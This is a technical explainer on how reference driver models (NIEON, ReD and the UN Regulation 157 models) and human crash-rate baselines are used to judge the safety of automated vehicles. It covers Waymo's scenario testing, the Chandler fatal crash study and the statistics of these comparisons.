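NIEON's braking is also based on recorded crashes and near-crashes. Deceleration rises by 30 m/s² every second until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes about 0.28 seconds. Engineers call this rate of change jerk, and NIEON's is more than twice the 12.65 m/s³ used in the UN models. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that people press the brake faster in more urgent situations, but in NIEON only the response time depends on the conflict, and the jerk is always the same.

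Unlike the drivers in the UN models, NIEON can also swerve. It steers toward a point 4 m to the side and, at 20 m/s, 22 m ahead. It can turn the steering wheel at up to 720 degrees per second, a rate taken from an American rollover test that most drivers can achieve. Its sideways acceleration cannot exceed 6.4 m/s² or build up faster than 16 m/s³, limits that come from human near-crashes. At these limits, a car moving at 20 m/s needs about one second, or 20 m of road, to move 2 m sideways. Braking to a stop would take about 27 m. Swerving may therefore prevent a collision that braking alone could not.

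The modelers exclude swerves that leave the road or hit a fixed object. When another vehicle crosses the driver's path, they also don't let the driver swerve against its direction of travel if it could brake at 4 m/s² and stop in the way. They reason that people are unlikely to steer for a gap that might close. This restriction removes some of the hindsight that NIEON gains by trying several maneuvers and keeping the best.

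### How braking and delay set the bar

Model 1's driver, traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), needs about 55 m to stop for a stationary obstacle: 23 m during the 1.15-second delay, 11.5 m while the braking builds up, and 20.7 m at full braking. NIEON has no fixed delay, but if it is given the same 1.15-second delay, so that only the braking differs, it stops in about 50 m.

| Modeled driver | Delay | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
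|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN model 1 | 1.15 s | 23 m | 32 m | 55 m |
| UN model 2, braking at its hardest | 0.75 s | 15 m | 38 m | 53 m |
| NIEON's braking with model 1's delay | 1.15 s | 23 m | 27 m | 50 m |

If the obstacle is 50 m away, NIEON stops just short of it, while model 1's driver hits it at about 32 km/h. The collision therefore counts as preventable under NIEON but not under model 1, even though both drivers are watching the road and begin to brake at the same moment. About 3.4 m of the difference in stopping distance comes from how quickly the driver presses the brake, and the other 2 m from how hard the car finally brakes.

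Each additional 0.1 seconds of delay adds 2 m at this speed, so a modeler could remove the difference between the two drivers by making model 1 respond 0.27 seconds sooner. Model 2's driver brakes much less hard than model 1's but stops in 2 m less, because it responds 0.4 seconds earlier. These differences are too small for a passenger to notice, but they determine which collisions a system may have without failing the test.

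The initial gap matters just as much. The regulation's two-second gap is 40 m at this speed, and a car ahead that brakes at 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity, travels about 20 m before it stops. Model 1's driver therefore has 60 m to stop and needs only 55 m. This agrees with the United Nations' own simulations, in which the driver avoids a crash whenever the car ahead brakes at up to 1 g. With a 1.5-second gap, Model 1's driver has only about 50 m and crashes, while NIEON's driver can just stop in time. Model 1's driver therefore avoids the crash partly because the modelers started it at a safe following distance.

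### ReD: a driver who predicts and plans

Waymo's newer Reference Driver, ReD, simulates how a driver perceives, predicts and plans, in 0.2-second steps. Schumann and colleagues, from Waymo and Delft University of Technology, based it on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people perceive and act to minimize surprise.

The driver has to infer the distance and speed of the car ahead from how large the car appears and how fast its image grows, rather than receiving the exact values. This rate of growth, called looming, is roughly the car's width multiplied by the closing speed and divided by the square of the distance. The driver cannot detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second, a threshold from earlier research. For a car 1.72 m wide, the driver can therefore detect a closing speed of 5 m/s only within about 63 m, and one of 1 m/s only within about 28 m.

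Next, the driver predicts what the other vehicle might do over the following six seconds. The model represents the driver's beliefs with 75 samples, called particles, and moves each one forward with some random variation in steering and speed. It gives more weight to futures in which the other vehicle follows the norms of the road, such as keeping its lane or giving way. If the driver gave every physically possible path equal weight, a car in the next lane would always seem about to swerve, and the driver would brake constantly. Once the other vehicle starts to break a norm, the driver stops relying on that norm and gives more weight to dangerous futures. Schumann and colleagues call this method a norm-conditioned particle filter.

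The driver also has a plan, which is usually to carry on. At each step, the model calculates how far the plan's expected results fall short of the best possible results, and treats the shortfall as surprise. It multiplies the surprise by a small constant, about 1.1 millionths, and adds the result to a running total. When the total reaches 1, the driver makes a new plan. This takes nine steps, or 1.8 seconds, if the surprise is 100,000 units per step, and three steps, or 0.6 seconds, if it is 300,000. ReD's driver therefore responds faster to a more serious conflict, even though the modelers don't specify a reaction time.

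To make a new plan, the driver considers 100 sequences of steering and acceleration, keeps the best 10, generates another 100 similar to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The driver then chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is the negative of the sum of the plan's pragmatic and epistemic values. Pragmatic value is high when the driver expects to keep the desired speed, stay in the lane, and avoid harsh maneuvers, collisions, and situations that could lead to collisions. Epistemic value is high when a plan will provide useful information, such as a view past a parked truck. Epistemic value made little difference in the emergencies that Schumann and colleagues simulated, where the driver had few ways to learn more.

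In one simulation, ReD follows another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds. When that car brakes, the simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive it, another 0.6 seconds for the surprise to reach the threshold, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake. The simulation produces this response time of 1.4 seconds, whereas in model 1 the delay is an input. ReD can also revise its plan during a maneuver. In a more urgent simulation, at 25 m/s with a one-second gap, the driver brakes and swerves, then revises the plan twice more.

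ReD still depends on many human choices. Thirteen of its main parameters were set by hand, usually after trying only three or four values for each. Some of these parameters determine how bad the modeled driver considers different outcomes. Leaving the road has a value of −15,000, a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s −10,000, and driving in the wrong lane −1,000. A driver with these preferences will cross into the opposite lane much more readily than leave the road, which may be sensible or fatal depending on the road.

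The number of plans the driver considers has a large effect on the crash rate too. In one scenario, an oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane at an angle that leaves no obvious escape. ReD crashed in 82% of these simulations. When Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. They kept the smaller number of plans because people also consider few options under time pressure. A regulator who wanted a more demanding benchmark could raise the number, but the modeled driver would then consider more plans than people do in the same time.

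Removing the random variation from the driver's predictions had an even stronger effect, and ReD then avoided every collision in that scenario. But it did so by swerving early because it predicted that the oncoming car would keep drifting. If that car had returned to its lane, the swerve could have caused a crash. A modeler who judges a driver only by collisions in recorded events may therefore prefer an overconfident driver whose predictions happened to be right.

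Schumann and colleagues tuned ReD to several kinds of human data, including a combined analysis of earlier studies of brake response times, records of how hard drivers braked in instrumented cars in the United States and Africa, and a simulator study in Leeds with the drifting oncoming car. They then tested it without further tuning on a Canadian simulator study in which a car fails to give way at an intersection. ReD's typical response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of people's. In the Leeds study, most participants crashed at the most difficult angle, and the modelers wanted ReD to reproduce that. When Waymo calls the model careful and competent, this means an attentive driver with typical abilities, not an expert.

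### A single response or a range

NIEON's point estimate gives one result for each conflict, which is easy to use but doesn't show how much attentive people differ. Suppose their delays are spread evenly around 1.15 seconds, with 90% between 0.65 and 1.65 seconds. With NIEON's braking from 20 m/s, a driver at the fast end of that range stops in about 40 m and one at the slow end in about 60 m. If an obstacle is 50 m away, an attentive driver always stops in time under the point estimate, but nearly half of these drivers would hit it. If it is 49 m away, the model driver always crashes, but more than 40% of these drivers would stop.

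A distribution would show the authority how close the decision is, but someone must still choose the percentile that a system has to match. The slow and fast ends of the range differ by 20 m, four times the difference between model 1's braking and NIEON's. The word "attentive" therefore doesn't fully specify the threshold, even if everyone agrees which drivers qualify.

ReD gives slightly different results each run because it samples its predictions and plans at random. But every run uses the same parameters, as if one person faced the same emergency again and again, and its response times vary less than those of a group of people. Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a more ambitious alternative, a large model that learns from drone recordings and predicts the whole range of human behavior. A developer could then check whether a system falls between,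 say, the 5th and 95th percentiles of human drivers in a given situation. They have collected more than 7.5 million trajectories, but their paper does not present a working model.

Such a model would have to learn mainly from ordinary traffic, because emergencies are rare. Schumann and colleagues tried an existing learned model on the drifting oncoming car and found that it did not capture human behavior well, probably for this reason. More recordings will help only if they include enough emergencies. To model attentive drivers, a modeler must also identify which of the recorded drivers were paying attention, and drone footage doesn't show where a driver is looking.

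### Marking the start by hand or by computer

NIEON's response time depends on when an annotator thinks the surprising evidence began. Written guidance can make annotators more consistent, but someone who has watched the collision may spot its first sign sooner than a driver would. At 20 m/s, an annotation that moves the predicted response by 0.2 seconds changes the stopping point by 4 m. Hand annotation also takes time, which limits how many scenarios a company can test.

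A computer could find the onset instead. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) uses a machine-learning model that predicts where each road user is likely to be over the next few seconds. If a car ends up somewhere the model had given a low probability, the event is surprising. The simplest measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. An outcome with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Another measure in the paper, Antithesis, compares two predictions and responds only when an outcome that was unlikely in the earlier one becomes more likely in the later one.

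The researchers demonstrated these measures on two real events, a sudden cut-in and a car that braked abruptly during a turn. Automation made the process repeatable, but they still had to decide how old the earlier prediction should be. When they used an older prediction, the peak in surprise started earlier. A modeler who counted the driver's reaction time from such a peak would therefore change it by choosing this setting, much as an annotator does by choosing a video frame. The advantage is that the modeler chooses the setting once, openly, and applies it to every event.

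Waymo describes ReD as fully automated, with no need for human annotations or hand-coded rules, and says this could allow tests on thousands of scenarios. But in the published research, Schumann and colleagues programmed the norms separately for each scenario, such as staying in lane for one and giving way for another. They consider a general version feasible but did not build one, to save computing effort. Anyone relying on a ReD result needs to know how that version handles norms, because norms affect how long the simulated driver trusts a car that is about to do something dangerous. Without norms, ReD avoided the collision in nearly every simulation of the intersection.

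### Reacting or anticipating

The builder must also decide how long before the emergency to start modeling the driver. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) starts the safety evaluation when a risk has materialized and directly affects the driving. The association argues that uniform criteria would be inappropriate before that point, such as when a truck's load looks likely to fall, because it is not yet clear whether there will be a collision. It sees how a system anticipates such risks as a matter for competition between manufacturers.

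Mattas and colleagues object that an automated vehicle, unlike an emergency braking system, is responsible for staying out of emergencies. They cite a study of cut-ins in Shanghai in which drivers predicted danger and acted to prevent it.

Each side has a point about a different situation. In a cut-in, model 2 needs only the positions, speeds and sizes of two cars to calculate when to ease off, so a regulator can write a uniform rule for anticipation. Recognizing a loose load requires knowledge that nobody has reduced to a formula. A regulator could reasonably include anticipation of cut-ins but not of loose loads.

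NIEON does not model anything before the conflict. Waymo says ReD can, but the emergencies in the published research all begin with another vehicle's sudden or unexpected move. The research version of ReD also assumes that the other vehicle won't respond to the driver's actions, which is a bigger limitation in the seconds before a conflict, when drivers often negotiate by slowing down or edging forward.

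Modeling a driver who anticipates conflicts also changes what the test measures. If ReD and an automated system both start ten seconds before a cut-in, they may reach it at different speeds, or one may have dropped back far enough that no conflict occurs. The result then reflects both how well each driver prevents conflicts and how well it escapes them once they begin. To find out why a system did worse, engineers would have to run the test again from the moment of conflict, with both drivers at the same speed and position.

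## Testing a system against the model, and the model against real drivers

To compare an automated driving system with a reference driver, engineers put both through the same emergencies in simulation. They gather records of crashes, near-crashes and other dangerous events, and reconstruct how each vehicle and person moved. They then replay each event twice, replacing the original driver first with the automated system and then with the reference driver. This method is called counterfactual simulation. For every replay, they record whether the car hit anything and estimate the risk of serious injury, then use a set rule to decide from the results whether the system passes. Each step involves choices that can make the test easier or harder for the system.

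### How Waymo chooses the emergencies

Waymo calls its version of this procedure Collision Avoidance Testing. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents it as one of several scenario-based programs, this one for urgent situations that other road users cause. According to Kusano and colleagues, engineers begin by systematically listing combinations of road users, their movements, and the signs or signals present. They cross out any combination that can't lead to a conflict or that the taxi service won't encounter, and check the rest against national crash databases. The databases contain little about the seconds before a crash, so the engineers also use video from instrumented cars and dashcams.

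Before Waymo's driverless cars moved from suburban Chandler to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, the company compared driving data from these places. In San Francisco, its cars were 50 times more likely than in Chandler to encounter more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds, so engineers added scenarios in which someone steps out of a crowd. They also added one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

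Most scenarios start on a closed track, where staff act out the conflict at a safe distance and an instrumented car records it. Engineers can then change the positions or speeds in the recording to make the situation more urgent. They create some scenarios, such as those at high speed, entirely in software because staging them would be too dangerous.

Waymo concentrates on scenarios that separate better drivers from worse ones, because engineers learn little from a scenario in which NIEON always or never collides. To check a group of similar scenarios, they run NIEON with several response times and count its collisions. A slower NIEON should collide more often. If the difference between the slower and faster versions isn't statistically significant, the engineers add scenarios to the group.

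This saves computing time, but it can miss software failures in situations that an attentive person finds easy. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge this, and Waymo relies on other methods to find such failures, including hazard analysis and simulations based on ordinary driving.

The library also had gaps. Waymo reviewed 419 road-test events in which a safety driver took over and a simulation without the takeover ended in a collision. The library had no comparable scenario for 106 of them (25%). Many of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers hadn't foreseen. Waymo added scenarios to cover them, but the next few hundred events would probably reveal more gaps.

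### The pass rule

The evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenarios. The potential conflict was with a pedestrian or cyclist in 48% of them and with a vehicle in the rest. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups, such as vehicles that cut across the car's path. To pass, the Waymo system had to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious-injury events in every group, across all the vehicle scenarios, and across all the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios. It passed all 74 of these comparisons.

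In this test, a serious-injury event is a collision whose risk of serious injury exceeds a set threshold. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles and 10% for those involving adult pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. For child pedestrians it is 1.5%, because the injury model doesn't account for age. A crash between two cars with a 4% risk of serious injury therefore counts only as a collision, as a gentle bump does.

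Waymo makes NIEON respond faster or slower by changing one number in the response-time model, which is roughly like choosing a different percentile of attentive drivers. The company uses a faster NIEON for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which are more likely to be severe, than for collisions with vehicles. It says it continually tightens both settings. Kusano and colleagues don't publish the values, so outsiders can't tell which percentile the system had to match or whether the standard was the same from year to year.

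The rule has no margin for chance, although the simulator gives slightly different results on each run. When Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision score in a group usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so the score could change by five or six collisions. A system that scores three collisions better than NIEON in such a group might score worse than NIEON on the next run.

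The test ignores some collisions, such as when the car swerves into the next lane to avoid a cyclist and another vehicle then hits it, because engineers would have to guess how that vehicle's driver would behave. Counts of the remaining collisions can also be misleading. One software release had more collisions than its predecessor in a group of pedestrian scenarios, apparently because it drove more cautiously. It braked early and hard where the older version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The release still met the pass rule, and Waymo decided it needed no further testing on this point.

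Waymo checks the simulator by reproducing about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. It requires the simulation to show at least as many collisions as the track tests. The cars may hit their targets, so Waymo uses soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. The check therefore provides little evidence about conflicts between vehicles, which make up just over half of the library.

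### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo's study of real fatal crashes is much smaller, but an outsider can follow it case by case. Scanlon and colleagues started with every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and kept those that could test emergency responses.

| Condition | What remained |
|---|---|
| Fatal crash in Chandler, 2008–2017 | 107 crashes |
| Authorities supplied the records | 92 crashes |
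| Engineers could reconstruct it | 91 crashes |
| Road user took part in the first collision | 166 road users |
| Light vehicle with nothing in tow | 110 vehicles |
| Road that the Waymo system could use, with a limit of 45 mph or less | 91 vehicles, in 72 crashes |
| Driver was responding to someone else's surprising move | 39 vehicles |
| Not a car that someone hit from behind | 36 vehicles |
| Waymo system needed urgent braking or steering | 16 vehicles |

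In the other 52 of the 91 vehicles, the driver had made the surprising move, for example by failing to yield. The simulated Waymo system never repeated these mistakes. It also avoided 20 of the 36 remaining collisions without an urgent maneuver, which left 16 conflicts for the comparison with NIEON. These are the conflicts this software got into, so a different system would have faced a different set.

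The Waymo system prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Both avoided all seven that involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on conflicts. The other nine were at intersections, where the Waymo system avoided five and NIEON three.

The study by Scanlon and colleagues used the version of the software that Waymo's taxis in Chandler were running when the researchers wrote the paper in 2022. SAE International, an engineering society, published the paper in April 2026, when that software was about four years old.

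### What 16 conflicts can show

If someone wants to know how the two drivers would compare in other conflicts of this kind, 16 cases are very few. A 95% Wilson interval is a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed proportion, and it works fairly well for small samples. If *p* is the proportion of collisions prevented in *n* conflicts, and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

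[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For the Waymo system, which prevented 12 of 16 collisions, this gives a plausible prevention rate of about 51% to 90%. For NIEON, which prevented 10 of 16, it gives about 39% to 82%. Most of the system's range is therefore also plausible for NIEON.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially when both drivers face the same conflicts. Comparing them conflict by conflict is fairer, but it doesn't help much here. Both drivers avoided the collision in ten conflicts and both collided in four. In the other two, only the Waymo system avoided it. If the drivers were equally good and each of those two results were a coin toss, the same driver would do better in both half the time.

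With six disagreements, all in the system's favor, the probability of a result this one-sided would fall to 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, below the usual 5% limit. The drivers disagreed in one conflict out of eight, so a study would need about 48 conflicts to produce six disagreements, and Chandler had 16 in ten years.

The injury results are more informative because they also account for the severity of the remaining collisions. Scanlon and colleagues estimated the probability of a serious injury in each crash from the speed and direction of impact, then compared the sum of these probabilities with the sum for the original crashes. The Waymo system removed 93% of the serious injury risk, and NIEON removed 84%.

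The Waymo system had a lower injury risk than NIEON in all six conflicts in which NIEON crashed. It avoided the crash in two of them and had a less dangerous collision in the other four. By the coin-toss calculation, a result this lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so it is better evidence of a difference than the number of collisions prevented.

But the six cases are so similar that they are closer to one finding than to six. In all of them, someone turned left across the car's path, and the Waymo system did better mainly because it responded earlier. In three, NIEON hadn't started to brake or steer before the impact. The study gives good reason to think that the 2022 software responded sooner than NIEON to left-turning vehicles. Waymo could have narrowed the gap by setting a shorter response time for NIEON.

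Comparing either result with the original drivers, who avoided none of these collisions, would be a mistake because researchers selected only crashes in which somebody died. Other drivers in Chandler may have escaped similar conflicts, but they don't appear in a database of fatal crashes. The reconstructions also leave out most of the surrounding traffic, so a simulated driver may have had more room to swerve than a real one.

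Kusano and colleagues cite NIEON's 84% reduction in injury risk as support for using it as a benchmark. The figure shows that NIEON is much better than the drivers in these crashes, but not that an attentive person would do as well as NIEON, because no attentive person has driven through the same 16 conflicts. To find out whether a model drives like the people it represents, researchers have to compare it with people in the same emergencies.

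### The UN models in real near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues made this comparison for the two models in UN Regulation 157, both supposed to represent a competent and careful driver. They searched for cut-ins in recordings from an American project in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove instrumented cars. They reviewed 209 of 685 events and kept 38, leaving out distracted drivers, drivers who steered instead of braking, and events with poor video. The driver avoided a collision in all 38.

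The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from the video, frame by frame. They then removed the human driver's braking, so that the driver's car continued at a constant speed until the model braked. With no braking at all, the driver's car would have crashed in 24 of the 38 events.

UN model 1 reacted in 34 events. It braked later than the human in 27 of them (79%), and its median delay relative to the human was 0.5 seconds, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 12.5 m. The model crashed in three events, each involving a car that moved sideways relatively fast. Its fixed trigger point and delay do not depend on that speed. No collision followed in the four events where the model didn't react.

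UN model 2 reacted in all 38 events and never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of them, or 74%, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds, and in five events it was more than two seconds early. In one event, it braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues suspect that it responds to small sideways movements unrelated to a lane change. Earlier tests on German motorway traffic support this, because the model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking.

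Both kinds of error distort a safety test. Suppose attentive people would avoid a collision in 90 of 100 cut-ins. If the model reacts too slowly and avoids only 80, the test counts the other 20 collisions as unpreventable, so a system can pass despite ten collisions that people would have avoided. If the model is overcautious and avoids 97, a system that drives as well as attentive people would fail because of seven collisions that they couldn't have avoided either.

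A model that brakes too readily can gain this advantage by chance. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane and the model starts to brake. If the car suddenly cuts in two seconds later, the model avoids a crash because it has already slowed down. A careful person would have ignored the drift and might have crashed. A regulator may want to require more than a careful person can do, but it should choose that higher standard openly instead of calling it competent and careful driving.

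Excluding crashes from the sample favors the human drivers, but it probably made little difference, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. Olleja and colleagues discuss several other biases. Two-thirds of the drivers in their sample were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers. The recording project found near-crashes mainly by searching for harsh maneuvers, so it missed drivers who noticed the danger early and slowed gently, as well as those who never noticed it and avoided a crash by luck.

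The researchers aren't certain of the direction of these biases, but they believe the recorded drivers were about average or slightly less safe. If so, a competent and careful driver should brake earlier than they did, which makes model 1's late braking look worse and model 2's early braking easier to defend. The evidence against model 1 is therefore stronger, although it comes from a single type of conflict.

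### ReD in three scenarios

Schumann and colleagues tested ReD against human results in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Human evidence | ReD simulations | Where ReD matched people | Where it differed or lacked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | Combined results of earlier studies | 896 | Responded faster and braked harder in more urgent situations | Crashed at gaps of 0.5 seconds, for which there were no human data |
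| Oncoming car drifts across | 21 or 22 simulator drives at each of three angles | 64 per angle | Usually escaped in the same direction, and mostly crashed at the same angle | Steered at least half a second late when the car drifted at a shallow angle |
| Car turns into the driver's lane at an intersection | 26 simulator drives in each of two versions | 96 per version | Had similar response times and avoided most collisions in the same version | Crashed slightly less often than people in the harder version |

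The intersection is the best test of the three because ReD's developers had tuned the model to the other two. The Canadian researchers who collected the human data put each participant through three such conflicts. Schumann and colleagues used only the first, since people reacted faster once they knew what to expect. About 10% of the participants in the harder version crashed without visibly reacting. They may have been distracted, which would explain why ReD, which models a driver who is never distracted, crashed slightly less often than the participants did.

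With only 26 drives per version, however, even a close match is imprecise. If half of the participants crashed, the Wilson interval for the human crash rate would run from 32% to 68%. Models that crashed in 40% and 60% of their simulations would both be compatible with that result. Running ReD more often wouldn't narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of participants.

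It's hard to say whether ReD or the UN models are more realistic because they were tested differently. Schumann and colleagues checked whether ReD crashes where people crash, a test that Olleja and colleagues recommend but couldn't do with near-crashes alone. But most of ReD's detailed evidence comes from driving simulators, where participants know that nobody will get hurt. The three scenarios also don't include a cut-in, where both UN models did poorly. The most useful next step would be to run ReD and NIEON on the same 38 near-crashes.

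### Who runs the tests

Waymo built the system tested in the Chandler study, the reference driver it was compared with, and the simulator used for the comparison. All four authors worked for the company. Waymo hired an outside engineering firm to reconstruct the crashes without telling it who the client was or what the reconstructions were for, so the firm couldn't favor Waymo's system, even unconsciously. But Waymo's researchers made the later choices, including NIEON's response time.

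Waymo also decides what goes into its library of 13,000 scenarios, and its engineers can test changes on the same scenarios during development. Kusano and colleagues defend a fixed set because it lets them compare one release with the next, but a system can improve more on those scenarios than on new ones. An outside tester could check for this with events the developers have never seen.

Open-source versions of both UN models let outsiders test them. Olleja and colleagues, from universities in Sweden and Britain, hadn't built either model, but they found that a model already in a regulation crashes where ordinary drivers don't. They published the results in *Accident Analysis and Prevention* in 2025. Swedish public agencies and industry partners funded the work, and Volvo Cars paid for part of one researcher's time. The field is small, and two of the three researchers had written a 2016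 paper on emergency braking with two of the Waymo researchers who later worked on the Chandler study.

ReD is more open than NIEON was in the Chandler study. Three of the seven authors work at Delft University of Technology, and Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial license that allows researchers to publish benchmarks based on the code. Others can now rerun the three scenarios, change the hand-set parameters, or try the model on cut-ins. A rival manufacturer would probably need separate permission to use the code to prepare its own car for approval.

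Open code for the reference driver lets outsiders check only that half of the comparison. To repeat the Chandler result, they would also need the 2022 driving software, Waymo's simulator and the reconstructed crashes. A company has commercial reasons to keep its driving software private, but an approval authority can test it without a copy. The authority could choose the events and the reference driver's settings itself, keep them secret until the software is final, and then have its staff watch the manufacturer run the test.

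## Estimating the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers

A reference driver model predicts how an attentive person would handle one emergency, but not how often that person would crash over a million miles. To estimate that rate, an analyst can start with the crash record of all drivers and remove the effect of bad driving. The result is an idealized human baseline in crashes per mile, the same unit as a robotaxi fleet's safety record.

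### The subtraction formula

The analyst has to remove both the crashes that happened during the bad driving and the miles people covered while driving that way. If a behavior accounts for a share *c* of crashes and a share *m* of miles, then

crash rate without the behavior = average crash rate × (1 − *c*)/(1 − *m*).

In a hypothetical country, drunk drivers have 30% of the crashes and drive 2% of the miles. Sober drivers have the other 70% of crashes over 98% of the miles, so their crash rate per mile is 0.70/0.98, or about 71% of the average. An automated system that is 20% better than the average driver has 80% of the average rate, so it crashes about 12% more often per mile than a sober driver.

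A behavior's share of miles driven affects the estimate much more when the behavior is common. If drunk drivers drove 4% of the miles instead of 2%, the sober crash rate would rise only slightly, to 73% of the average. Distraction is far more common. In one American study, drivers were distracted in 68% of crashes but also in 52% of ordinary driving. An analyst who ignored the miles would conclude that attentive drivers crash 68% less often than average, but the formula, which accounts for mileage, gives 34%.

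The analyst must also count drivers rather than crashes, because drunk drivers hit sober ones. If every crash in the invented country involves two cars, and 30% of crashes involve one drunk driver, then only 15% of the drivers in crashes are drunk. The sober rate rises to 0.85/0.98, or 87% of the average, and the automated system now has a lower crash rate than sober drivers. The choice of unit also matters in real data. Waymo notes that American police reports for 2022 show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

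### Goodall's model driver

Police seldom know whether a driver was distracted or tired, and nobody records the condition of drivers who don't crash. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, avoided both problems by using data from a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers in their own cars over three years. Analysts had noted what the driver was doing in 905 crashes and in 19,732 randomly sampled intervals of ordinary driving. For each behavior, the crashes provide an estimate of *c* and the intervals provide an estimate of *m*.

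Goodall defines "model driving" as sober, rested, attentive and cautious. It accounted for 12.3% of the crashes, and Goodall inferred its share of ordinary driving from the figures for distraction. Distracted drivers had 68.3% of crashes in 51.9% of the driving, which is 1.32 times the average rate. An earlier analysis of the same data found that their risk was twice that of model drivers, so model drivers crash at about 0.66 times the average rate. At that rate, 12.3% of the crashes corresponds to 18.7% of the driving. After rounding, Goodall estimates that model drivers crash a third less often than average.

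| Kind of driving | Crashes per 100 million miles | Compared with all driving |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 2,020 | |
| Sober | 2,010 | 0.5% lower |
| Rested | 2,007 | 0.6% lower |
| Cautious | 1,479 | 27% lower |
| Attentive | 1,350 | 33% lower |
| Model driving | 1,347 | 33% lower |
| With a child in the rear seat | 673 | 67% lower |

Sobriety makes almost no difference to the overall crash rate, probably because that rate includes many low-speed bumps that cause no damage. It is nearly ten times the rate of crashes that police record. Alcohol plays a much larger role in fatal crashes, and Waymo cites federal data that list impaired driving among their top causes. Goodall also applies the one-third reduction to injuries and deaths, which probably makes the benchmark for deaths too lenient.

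The estimate may be too lenient for ordinary crashes too. Attentive driving made up 48.1% of driving and 31.7% of crashes. Subtracting model driving leaves attentive people who were impaired, tired or careless, with 29.4% of driving and 19.4% of crashes. That would mean they crashed no more often per mile than model drivers, which is hard to believe. If they crashed more often, model driving must have made up more than 18.7% of driving, and its crash rate must be lower than Goodall's figure. Model driving can't have made up more than 48.1% of driving, so the model driver's crash rate could be anywhere from 26% to 66% of the average. A rule-maker should treat "a third fewer crashes" as the least demanding version of this benchmark.

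### Drivers who put down the phone

*Replacement of distractions with other distractions* (2019) raises an objection to estimates of this kind. Earlier research found that drivers using a cell phone were three to four times as likely to crash, yet measures against phone use have not reduced crashes by much. One possible reason is that drivers who put down the phone do something else distracting instead.

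If drivers use a phone for 10% of their miles and crash three times as often while they do, the formula predicts 17% fewer crashes without phones. If they instead spend those miles eating or adjusting the radio, and this doubles their risk, crashes fall by only 8%. A benchmark that subtracts phone use alone is therefore stricter than the record of real drivers who replace their phones with other distractions.

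Goodall's model driver has no distractions of any kind, so the benchmark doesn't change when real drivers replace one distraction with another. But because they do this, banning one distraction won't turn ordinary people into model drivers, which matters to anyone who sees better human driving as the alternative to automation.

The formula also assumes that sober, attentive driving happens in similar conditions to drunk or distracted driving. Drunk driving is more common late at night, when crash rates are generally higher even without alcohol, so subtracting it also removes some dangerous hours and makes sober drivers look safer than they are. Phone use may cause the opposite error. If people put their phones down when traffic gets difficult, attentive driving includes more than its share of difficult moments, which makes attentive drivers look less safe than they are.

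### Waymo's record against average drivers

Waymo does not publish a crash rate for sober drivers because it lacks local figures for how many miles impaired people drive. It compares its fleet with all human drivers in the same places, as positive risk balance requires. The fleet's 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 were mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

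The human rate comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Dense districts have more crashes, so Waymo weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there. It can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, have also calculated human crash rates for freeways, but the fleet has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.

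Under-reporting complicates the comparison because robotaxi companies must report minor scrapes that most people would never mention to the police. Waymo focuses on more serious outcomes and, for injury crashes, raises the human rate to account for the federal estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. It does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

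Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) handled the problem differently in *Rise of the machines*, the independent study that found 68% fewer crashes. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, and counted every "maybe" against the automated cars. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the "yes" or "maybe" crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The study is a preprint, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgments are subjective.

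In the table, "expected" is the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The ranges for Waymo's own data come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Source | Expected | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes a person would report | Teoh and colleagues | 203 | 64 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Injury crashes | Teoh and colleagues | 74 | 14 | 81% (68–89%) |
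| Injury crashes | Waymo | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
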